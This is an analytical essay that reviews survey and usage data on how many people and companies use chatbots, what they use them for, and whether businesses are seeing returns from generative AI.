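A wrong answer can spread widely because so many people use the same few chatbots. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. Google's Gemini app has passed one billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who opens a chatbot once a month counts in every monthly total but in only one out of every four or five weekly totals. They also can't be added together, because many people use both.

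### How many adults use chatbots, and how many pay

About half of American adults (49%) use a chatbot, 34% do so at least several times a week and 24% do so every day. These figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Among people in upper-income families, 66% use them, compared with 41% in lower-income families.

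In August 2024, Pew found that 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot. In its new question, Pew asks whether people "ever use" one, which should exclude those who tried it once and gave up, so actual growth may be somewhat larger than the change in the figures.

Many people who try a chatbot don't become regular users. In a survey of several countries, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 61% of people had ever used a standalone tool such as ChatGPT, but only 34% used one weekly. Weekly use had nearly doubled from 18% a year earlier.

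Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, so roughly 6% of users were paying, not counting people whose employer pays for an account. Personal questions are most common on the free plan, where about three quarters of requests in September 2026 had nothing to do with work, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Free models did worse than paid ones in Saturn's test of financial questions, so most people who ask about their own savings probably get weaker answers.

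### How OpenAI classifies messages

Surveys depend on people's memory, but a company can look at what its users type. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues from OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, draws on this kind of data. According to Sherwood News, the sample was about a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025 by logged-in adults who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations.

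A language model followed written instructions to give each message a label from a detailed list, and no person read the messages. The team then grouped the labels into seven broad topics. The model also classified each message by whether it concerned work and whether the user was "asking" (seeking information or advice), "doing" (wanting the chatbot to produce something) or "expressing" (sharing a view or feeling without wanting either). A request to polish an email to a client would probably count as writing, work and doing.

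Three topics made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts practical guidance at 28.3%, writing at 28.1% and seeking information at 21.3%. Practical guidance is advice fitted to the person, such as a workout plan or homework help, and tutoring alone made up about 10% of all messages. Seeking information is closer to a web search. Programming was a fairly small share, and relationship advice and personal reflection together came to 1.9%, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and for a task to be done in 40%.

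OpenAI now publishes updated figures using the same instructions and a million messages a month. The table gives some of the results from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026).

| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
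| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that seeking information now accounts for about one message in five, roughly the same share as writing. Self-expression and other uses make up about a sixth.

The new figures are not comparable with those in the 2025 paper, because OpenAI also revised the earlier months. In the paper, non-work messages were above 70% of the total by June 2025, while in the new series they were 67.8% in September 2026. Combining the two would suggest that the share of work messages had grown, but the new series shows a large fall.

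The number of work requests has probably risen even though their share has fallen. This would be true if total requests have grown by more than 60% since July 2024, and OpenAI's weekly users grew by about 70% between mid-2025 and September 2026 alone. Some work has presumably also moved to services these figures leave out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only plans that individuals manage themselves, and excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

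Each company sees only how people use its own chatbot. If someone plans meals with ChatGPT, edits reports with Claude and looks things up in Gemini, OpenAI's data will show only the meal planning. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) points out that most of what is known about everyday use comes from the industry. OpenAI publishes its classification instructions, but outsiders can't check the labels against the private messages.

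### Whether people keep to low-risk questions

Errors would matter much less if people used chatbots only to draft emails and make pictures. Marcus predicted in 2025 that many people would use them for brainstorming and first drafts. Writing is still a common use, but its share has fallen, and practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. Pew's survey shows how many people use chatbots for more than brainstorming and writing.

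| Use | Share of chatbot users | Share of all US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Tasks at work (people with jobs only) | 63% | 38% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

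So one in five American adults uses a chatbot for medical advice. This is good evidence that consumers don't avoid high-stakes subjects. It is weaker evidence of how much they rely on the answers, because someone who once asked about a blister counts the same as someone who asks about chemotherapy every week, and people who ask for advice may not follow it.

Neither Pew's list of uses nor OpenAI's seven topics include law or money, so neither source has a comparable figure for them. A question about a tenancy agreement could fall under practical guidance, seeking information or writing, depending on its wording. United Nations University gives "What should I look for when choosing a health plan?" as an example of seeking information, though the question concerns both money and health.

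Counting messages makes sensitive uses look much rarer than counting people does. Only 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study concerned relationships or personal reflection, while 20% of the chatbot users in Pew's survey sometimes want emotional support or advice. The two populations differ, but both figures could be right even for a single group. If someone sends 300 messages a year and one of them, which could be the most dangerous, is about whether two medicines are safe together, that person uses a chatbot for medical advice even though only 0.3% of their messages are medical.

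ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University, so even a 1.9% share is about 48 million messages a day.

The topic of a request is a poor guide to its risk. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide was asking about his diet, and a classifier would probably have grouped his question with requests for recipes and exercise plans. OpenAI's classification of work requests has the same limit. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions and solving problems is the most common work activity among American users, at 21.6% of their work requests, and that giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. These labels don't distinguish deciding where to hold a staff lunch from deciding whether to dismiss someone.

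OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as they are outside it, where asking remains the largest category. A person can test a spreadsheet ChatGPT makes, but someone who asks it whether a pain is serious can do little except believe the answer or ask somebody else.

### What young people do

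In Pew's survey, one in five adults under 30 said they turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49 and a smaller share of those over 50.

Young adults still send a large share of ChatGPT's messages, but older people are catching up. Rijo reports that users aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of consumer requests in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026. The share of US adults under 30 who use ChatGPT rose from 58% to 61% between 2025 and 2026, while the share among those aged 30 to 49 rose from 41% to 55%, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). Neither set of figures covers anyone under 18.

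About three in ten adults under 30 told Pew that they are extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. This gap is partly because so few older people use chatbots. People were rating their own ability, so the answers can't show whether confident users are better at noticing mistakes.

### Whether users trust and check the answers

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette reports that use was higher among people under 35, at 16%, and did not rise in the UK or the US.

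The Decoder reports in *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news, but only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. Most users who don't say they trust it therefore don't routinely open the links either, which fits the earlier distinction between scepticism and verification. Citations thus protect few readers, and the European broadcasters' test found that chatbots' sources are often missing or misleading. Some readers may check in other ways, such as looking at a news site they already follow. People may also take more care with a medical answer than with a headline, but these figures don't show whether they do.

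Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 45% told Pew that not trusting chatbots to give accurate information was a major reason, and another 30% called it a minor reason. Lack of interest and concern about personal information were more common major reasons, at 60% and 54%. Chatbot users are therefore probably more trusting than the public as a whole, so surveys of public attitudes may overstate how sceptically users read the answers.

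In the same survey, 58% of users said chatbots make them better informed, and 10% said chatbots make them less informed. But someone who believed a false answer would also feel better informed.

### Repeated use as evidence

People can judge well whether a chatbot saves them effort, and their behaviour suggests that it often does. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new accounts and found that after six months users sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up and had tried twice as many kinds of task. In Pew's survey, 61% of users said that chatbots help their productivity and 9% said that they hurt it.

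OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, so the number of tasks could only go up, and its rise is less impressive than it sounds. The number of messages can fall, so its growth is better evidence. It is still an imperfect measure of satisfaction, because a user who has to correct the chatbot twice sends three messages when a good first answer would have required only one.

Even a perfect measure of user satisfaction would not measure reliability, because users can only respond to the mistakes they notice. People who get a clumsy email or a recipe that doesn't work will notice, and may stop asking for that kind of help. But if an answer leaves out a side effect or a tax deadline, they may be just as pleased as if it were complete, and will come back. This should move people away from tasks where chatbots fail visibly and towards tasks where they either succeed or fail unnoticed.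 The growing use of chatbots for advice is consistent with the advice being good and with its mistakes going unnoticed. To tell which is happening, a company would have to contact users some weeks later and ask how the advice turned out, as Penda Health did when it phoned its patients.

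## How many companies use generative AI, and whether it pays

Recent estimates of the share of companies using AI range from a fifth to nine in ten. Most people who use AI at work say it makes them more productive, but most executives report no effect on their company's productivity or profit. Companies should find it easier than individual users to tell whether chatbots help them, because they keep accounts, but those accounts have so far provided little evidence.

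### From a fifth of companies to nine in ten

The lowest estimates come from official surveys. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses with employees whether they used AI in the past two weeks. For the period ending on 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use has grown slightly faster than companies expected. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it.

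Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable because the Census Bureau has changed its question. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about any business function instead of only "producing goods or services". In October 2026, because of an executive order, the bureau changed the wording again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The results barely moved, so businesses seem to have understood the question.

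In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. These figures cover much more than chatbots, and only 8.8% of EU businesses used AI to generate written or spoken language.

Ramp provides payment cards to American companies and tracks what they buy with them. In July 2026, 56% of its customers paid for AI, while 22% of businesses told the Census Bureau they used it, according to TechInformed. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's data miss free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's figure should then be the lower one if both sources covered the same businesses. It is higher, probably because Ramp's customers are unusually quick to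 buy new software.

Surveys of workers and executives also give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several from 2025. In one by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work. In another, executives' answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at companies that used AI, and 54% at companies that used language models. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the companies used AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, 89%, from the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey.

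| Who counts | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU businesses with ten or more employees | Any AI | 2025 | 20% |
| US businesses with employees | Any AI in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25% |
| Ramp's customers | Paying for AI | July 2026 | 56% |
| US workers (Gallup) | AI every day | Mid-2025 | 8% |
| US workers (Bick, Blandin and Deming) | Generative AI every day | November 2025 | 12% |
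| US workers (Bick, Blandin and Deming) | Any generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US labour force, by employer | The employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Businesses in four countries | Any AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| Organisations of McKinsey's respondents | Regular use in one business function | May to June 2026 | 89% |

Allen thinks survey estimates vary mainly because some surveys count companies and others count workers. Companies with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% and employ 56%. Large companies also use AI more. In Willison's chart of the Census data, about 41% of companies with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

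Company size can't explain most of the gap, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment, which raises the share from 18% to 32%. That is still 46 points below the executives' 78%, which is the same kind of measure from about the same time. The rest must come from how the surveys word the question and who answers it. People filling in the Census form may count only substantial use, and about one in ten say they don't know. Executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

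The workers' answers suggest that the Census figure is too low. In November 2025, 35% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week. Yet by the bureau's count, only 32% worked at companies that used any AI, and not everyone at those companies uses it. Some workers who used AI were self-employed, but many probably worked for companies that told the bureau they didn't use it. The executives' 78% is better understood, as Allen reads it, as an upper limit on how many workers could have access to AI at their company.

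### What McKinsey's respondents say

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June 2026 about their organisations' use of AI and its results. Among respondents whose organisations use AI, 44% said their organisations had moved past experiments and pilots and were scaling it, up from 38% a year earlier.

Chatbots have spread furthest, with 47% of respondents saying their organisation is scaling them. About two in ten say the same of agents. Among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% have scaled agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% in 2025, while the share for smaller organisations stayed at about 22%. The 40% includes companies that use agents widely in only one department, such as IT. Across all industries, no more than 12% have scaled agents in any single function, because different companies have started in different functions.

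Some 37% of respondents attribute any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) to AI, about the same as a year earlier. McKinsey calls an organisation a "high performer" if AI accounts for at least 5% of EBIT and has brought "significant" value. About 6% qualify, which is also unchanged. But 80% of respondents who use AI in their jobs report being more productive because of it, and half think they make better decisions with its help.

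Some companies that see no effect on total profit still save money in parts of the business. About 41% of respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management report lower costs there, though most of them report savings of 10% or less.

These figures have serious limits. The respondents are not a random sample of companies, and 36% work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, so large companies are heavily over-represented. The answers are the respondents' own estimates, and someone in marketing may have little idea how much AI contributes to EBIT. About 44% of those who rated their own productivity held top executive posts, so the 80% does not represent the typical employee's view. McKinsey also sells advice on how to use AI, so it benefits from a finding that AI helps individuals but that companies must transform themselves to profit from it. The finding that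 the financial results have not changed since 2025 is somewhat more trustworthy than the results themselves, because most of these biases were probably similar that year.

### What other executives report

The four-country survey has a better sample and found weaker returns. Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to reach senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs. More than 90% of them reported that AI had no effect on employment at their company over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee.

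The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. They expect it to increase output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%, so about half the productivity gain would come from having fewer employees. American workers, by contrast, expect AI to increase employment at their companies by 0.5%.

Chief executives in another survey were more positive about financial returns. PwC, which also sells advice on AI, asked 4,454 of them for its *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026). Only 12% said AI had both raised revenue and lowered costs, and 56% said it had done neither, which leaves about a third who reported one or the other. These results are less dramatic than the widely quoted claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, but they also suggest that large returns are uncommon.

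The Census Bureau's figures on jobs are closer to those of Yotzov and colleagues. Tabarrok reports that in a supplement from winter 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between those reporting increases and those reporting decreases.

OpenAI's August 2026 study of how much its business customers use ChatGPT does not show whether that use pays. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that revenue per employee had no meaningful association with how heavily employees used the chatbot, once the researchers allowed for other differences. The revenue figures dated from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, so they can show whether companies with higher revenue per employee went on to use it more, but not whether using it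 raised revenue.

### Why individual gains may not reach the accounts

Part of the gap between individuals and companies comes from comparing answers to different questions. McKinsey's respondents ticked a box to say that AI improved their productivity, which they could truthfully do whether it saved them ten minutes or a full day each week.

Many people also use AI too little to save much time. Executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If the same work would otherwise have taken two hours, they save half an hour, or 1.25% of a 40-hour week. That saving raises the company's profit only if it leads to extra sales or a smaller wage bill.

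Some of the most direct evidence suggests that productivity gains from AI take time to show up in revenue. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 financial executives, mostly at American companies, how much AI had raised productivity in 2025. The average answer was 1.8%. When the researchers calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI, they got about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in other sectors. They think the calculated gains are lower probably because better work takes time to bring in revenue and sales figures do not yet capture improvements in quality.

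Executives may also overestimate the gain. Baslandze and colleagues show that finance chiefs have forecast their companies' sales well in the past, but the effects of AI may be harder to forecast. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. Answers also depend heavily on the survey. If only 11% of companies had seen any effect on productivity, as in the four-country survey, those companies would need an average gain of about 16% to produce an overall average of 1.8%.

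Financial executives expected the revenue-based gains to roughly double in 2026, so that year's results can test the delay theory. McKinsey's flat EBIT figure is slight evidence against a short delay, because more companies were scaling AI but no more of them were profiting from it. A long delay remains possible. Computers were common in American offices by the late 1980s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the 1990s.

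**Unchanged workflows** would also keep individual gains from reaching customers. If a chatbot cuts the time to draft a contract from two hours to ten minutes, but approval still takes a week, the client gets the contract hardly any sooner. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

That is a large difference, but it is based on only 92 high performers, and companies may redesign their work because AI is already profitable for them. It also does not mean that redesign reliably leads to profit. By McKinsey's figures, about 425 respondents worked for organisations that had redesigned workflows, and only about 68 of those organisations, or 16%, were high performers, compared with about 2% of organisations that had not.

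Running costs matter mainly to heavy users. One in five of McKinsey's respondents says operating costs have limited their organisation's use of AI. But Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* puts the median company's spending at $11.38 per employee a month. Saving about 17 minutes of work a month would cover that for an employee who costs $40 an hour. The top 1% of companies spend $7,449 per employee a month, or nearly $90,000 a year, and need far larger gains to break even.

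Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price its customers pay per million tokens fell by 41% from its March 2026 peak, to $0.68. Besides subscriptions and tokens, companies also pay for training, for connecting AI to their own systems and for the time staff spend checking its output.

**Checking unreliable output** is the explanation most relevant to whether chatbots are dependable, but these surveys measure it poorly. The BetterUp and Stanford survey of "workslop", or hollow AI-generated work, allows a rough estimate of the time lost. If the 40% of employees who received workslop in a month each lost nearly two hours to it, the average loss would be about 45 minutes per employee, or 0.5% of working time. That would cancel a good part of a 1.25% saving. The estimate leaves out errors that people find in their own chatbot's answers.

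In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 42% of companies that did not invest in AI in 2025 gave the technology's immaturity as a reason, ahead of untrained staff at 36%. "Immature" could mean inaccurate or hard to connect to existing software. Euronews (2026) reported that the main barriers in Europe were a lack of expertise, data privacy and legal uncertainty. Companies that don't use AI may not know how often it makes mistakes, so it would be more useful to ask companies that do use it how many hours they spend checking and correcting its output.

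Even if AI works well, profits could stay flat because companies pass the benefits on to customers. Suppose several design firms charge $1,000 for a job that costs them $900. If AI lowers the cost to $850 for all of them, competition may push the price down to $950, and each firm would still earn $100 per job. McKinsey's respondents report happier customers, but that does not show that prices fell.

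Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, beyond what they paid for it. This figure covers only the value of the AI tools themselves, so it is not evidence that companies using AI are passing their savings on to customers. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to compare prices in industries that use AI heavily with prices in those that don't.

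## Abandoned projects and disappointed users

The claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail misdescribes the July 2025 report it comes from. Larger surveys do show disappointment with what companies got for their money, but little sign that they are giving up on chatbots.

### What the 95% refers to

*The GenAI Divide* (2025) is a report by MIT NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that works on connecting AI agents. The researchers interviewed and surveyed people at 52 organisations and reviewed 300 publicly announced AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had evaluated task-specific tools, such as a program for analysing contracts, but only 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. Nearly 40% reported that they had deployed general chatbots.

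The 95% is the share of all organisations that had no successful task-specific tool, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that did run a pilot, a quarter succeeded. The report caused some of the confusion by describing the same 5% in different places as a share of organisations, of pilots and of tools. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), the *Fortune* article that spread the claim, used the version about pilots in its headline.

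Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the fullest case against the report. The report counted a tool as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, which Wiblin calls an extremely high bar. A project that only broke even would probably have counted as a failure. But the report accepted the word of users or executives that a tool had such an effect, which is weak evidence.

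The time limit is a clearer problem. *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (2025) points out that the researchers observed projects for only six months. The researchers themselves reported that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so some of the "failures" may just have been unfinished.

The sample was also tiny. According to Wiblin, the researchers had 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, and the 5% seems to rest on the interviews alone. That would be about three of 52 organisations, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%. The critics' corrected figure is no more certain. If ten of the 52 organisations ran a pilot and three succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 7% to 65%. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the report never shows where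 its own 95% figure came from. Wiblin adds that all four of the report's authors were developing or selling AI agent technology, which the report recommends as the remedy.

The report also found that staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. The 90% is a share of companies, so a company could be counted even if only one employee was a regular user. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that people at work found chatbots useless.

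The tasks those people trusted chatbots with are more relevant to high-stakes use. Asked whether they would give a task to AI or to a junior colleague, 70% chose AI for drafting emails and 65% for basic analysis. For complex, long-term work, they preferred the human by nine to one. A lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool used ChatGPT for drafting instead, because it gave her better results. But she wanted something else for high-stakes work, because ChatGPT kept repeating the same mistakes. Marcus predicted roughly this division of labour, although the evidence comes from a small sample and from models that are now old.

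MIT NANDA blames tools that don't learn from feedback and plays down model quality as a cause. Yet its respondents ranked concerns about model quality as the second-biggest barrier, after unwillingness to adopt new tools. BigDATAwire notes that the report doesn't settle whether the tools or the companies were at fault.

### A survey with the opposite result

*Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) found that about three in four business leaders saw positive returns from generative AI. The survey, by the Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective, covered about 800 senior decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees. It ran in June and July 2025, so both reports describe the same period. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) describes how people shared the other report as proof that generative AI was failing and this one as proof that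 it was succeeding.

The two results are compatible. If a company buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff and each person saves half an hour a week, its managers could truthfully report a positive return to Wharton. The company would still not count towards MIT NANDA's 5%, because it has no task-specific tool.

Wharton's survey has a much larger sample, but it counts any positive return, however small, and some respondents were probably judging spending they had approved. Among vice-presidents and above, 81% saw a positive return, compared with 69% of middle managers, who are usually closer to the work. About 72% of leaders said they formally measured returns, so many of the answers may be based on more than impressions. But they may have measured hours saved rather than profit, which could explain why far fewer of McKinsey's respondents attributed any profit to AI.

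### How many projects companies abandon

The most quoted figures on abandoned projects come from S&P Global, a financial data company. Its May 2025 summary reported that the share of companies "abandoning the majority of their AI initiatives before they reach production" rose from 17% to 42% in a year. S&P Global (2025) also found that organisations scrapped an average of 46% of their projects between proof of concept and broad adoption.

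The 42% is therefore a share of companies, not of projects. It can also exaggerate a change, because a company that went from scrapping 49% of its projects to 51% would add to the rise. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), the survey asked people to estimate what percentage of their organisation's AI projects in proof of concept were abandoned before production. The question covered all kinds of AI. The 1,006 respondents answered in October and November 2024, so the figures don't cover current models.

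Abandoning a pilot isn't always a bad result, because companies run pilots to find out which ideas work. A company that tries 20 projects and keeps ten gains more working projects than one that tries two and keeps both. In the same survey, the share of organisations using generative AI rose from 41% to 60%, and companies in a hurry probably started more weak projects.

Other answers in the survey are better evidence of disappointment. The share of organisations reporting a positive effect from generative AI fell from 81% to 76% for revenue growth and from 79% to 74% for managing costs. Some 46% reported no "strong positive impact" on any of seven goals, while 19% reported one on most of them. The most common challenges in AI projects were budgets and confidence in accuracy, each named by 29%.

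Later results look somewhat better. The technology advisory firm ISG found in *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) that 31% of companies' priority AI uses were in full production, twice the share in 2024. Half of the projects were delivering the efficiency gains companies had expected, but only a quarter were delivering the expected returns from growth. Hanselman and Johnston (2026) report in *Agentic AI Use Cases* that companies in S&P Global's next survey judged most projects to be delivering value, but many projects were stuck in limited use.

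### Gartner's "trough of disillusionment"

Many articles about disappointment cite the "hype cycle", a curve that the research and advisory firm Gartner uses to describe how expectations of a technology change. Interest rises to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then falls into a "trough of disillusionment", when early users report poor performance and low returns. The technology is then supposed to recover as people learn how to use it.

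In 2025, Gartner described generative AI as heading into the "trough of disillusionment". CommPRO's *Generative AI Loses Its Shine as Marketers Turn to Data and Agents* reports that companies spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI projects in 2024, and that fewer than 30% of AI leaders said their chief executives were satisfied.

The survey figure is evidence, but the position on the curve is an analyst's judgement. People who expect chatbots to disappoint permanently and people who expect them to recover could both agree that they are in the trough today. The curve includes a recovery by design, so it isn't evidence that one is coming.

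By October 2026, Gartner (2026) thought that worries about generative AI had moved from what the models can do to how reliable the applications are and whether they pay. It expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks. This forecast comes from a company that sells advice on avoiding such failures.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

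Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known company to have changed its mind about relying on a chatbot for customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, which lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

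But Klarna never switched the assistant off. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the supposed reversal. Klarna gave up on the idea that a chatbot could serve every customer well, but kept using it for most of them.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs and let the affected staff keep them. It also announced a partnership with OpenAI that month.

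The bank overestimated how much work the bot would remove, which can happen even if every answer the bot gives is correct. Marcus refers to a "Klarna effect", in which companies rehire people after making extravagant claims about AI. Two cases can't show how common this is. They became news because the companies had announced the job savings, and a company that quietly replaces staff with a chatbot, or quietly rehires them, is much less likely to make headlines.

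### Marcus's financial argument

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November 2026, Marcus argues that selling generative AI doesn't make economic sense. AI companies build similar models from similar data, so none can keep a lead, and competition drives prices down. Models are expensive to run and increasingly expensive to train. He cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. Unreliable models also give customers poor returns. Even if models improve, he thinks they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars being invested.

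He also thinks that the chip maker Nvidia has propped up many of its customers by financing them, and that they will be in trouble if it stops. He points to falling share prices as a sign that a bubble is bursting, though he concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

Part of this argument does not depend on reliability. Even if chatbots never made mistakes, companies selling equally good ones could compete away their profits, and customers would benefit from the low prices. The claim about poor returns is different, because customers who get little from a product should eventually stop buying it.

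So far they are buying much more. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The same filing contains evidence for Marcus's view.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
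| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Operating margin after adjustments | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in dollar terms, from nearly $7 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Price cuts and contract discounts cost the company about $600 million between the two quarters, so the price competition Marcus describes is real, but so far its effect is small compared with the growth in sales. The operating loss includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

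Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger risk. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, with $70 billion due within a year. The $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company would struggle to pay if growth stopped.

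OpenAI's revenue growth seems to have stopped, at least for now. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that OpenAI's customers haven't increased their spending and that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter. OpenAI replies that it is growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

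Two months of flat revenue at one company is weak evidence that customers are tired of chatbots, because the period is short and they may be moving to a rival. Forlini reports that Google's latest model is gaining market share and that Anthropic is strong among businesses.

Share prices have not so far proved Marcus right either. He wrote that Anthropic would be lucky to be valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public. It got that valuation later in November, and by 4 December its shares were trading 45% higher. Nvidia's shares fell by 8% that day. Share prices mostly reflect what investors expect, and they can change a lot even when chatbots work no better or worse than before.

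Revenue is better evidence, but it shows only that customers are willing to pay. A company that pays for a pilot and abandons it six months later still adds to revenue.

### Disappointment and fear

Many people who dislike AI fear it, which is almost the opposite of finding it useless. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said that AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Someone who thought chatbots were a failure would have little reason to worry about the pace of development, unless they expected employers to replace staff with systems that don't work well.

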